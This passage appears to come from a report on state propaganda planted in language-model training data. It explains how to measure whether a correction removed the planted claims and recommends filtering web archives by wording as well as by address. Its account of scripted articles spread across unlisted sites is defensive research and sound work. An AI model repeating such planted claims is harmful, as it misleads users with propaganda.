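If the model repeated a claim in 30% of answers before the correction and 6% after it, and a clean model does so in 4%, the correction removed 24 of the 26 excess percentage points, or 92%. The test questions should differ in wording from the corrective examples and cover every language in use. The developer should also ask general questions to check that the correction hasn't damaged anything else.

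Whatever they do about the current model, developers should keep the planted material out of the next one. DFRLab proposes auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out material from known operations before training. The results of Study 1 suggest filtering by wording as well as by web address, because most copies of the scripted articles were on sites that no list of state outlets would include. Filtering by wording will also catch pages that quote propaganda to rebut it, so developers should check a sample of the matches before deleting them all.
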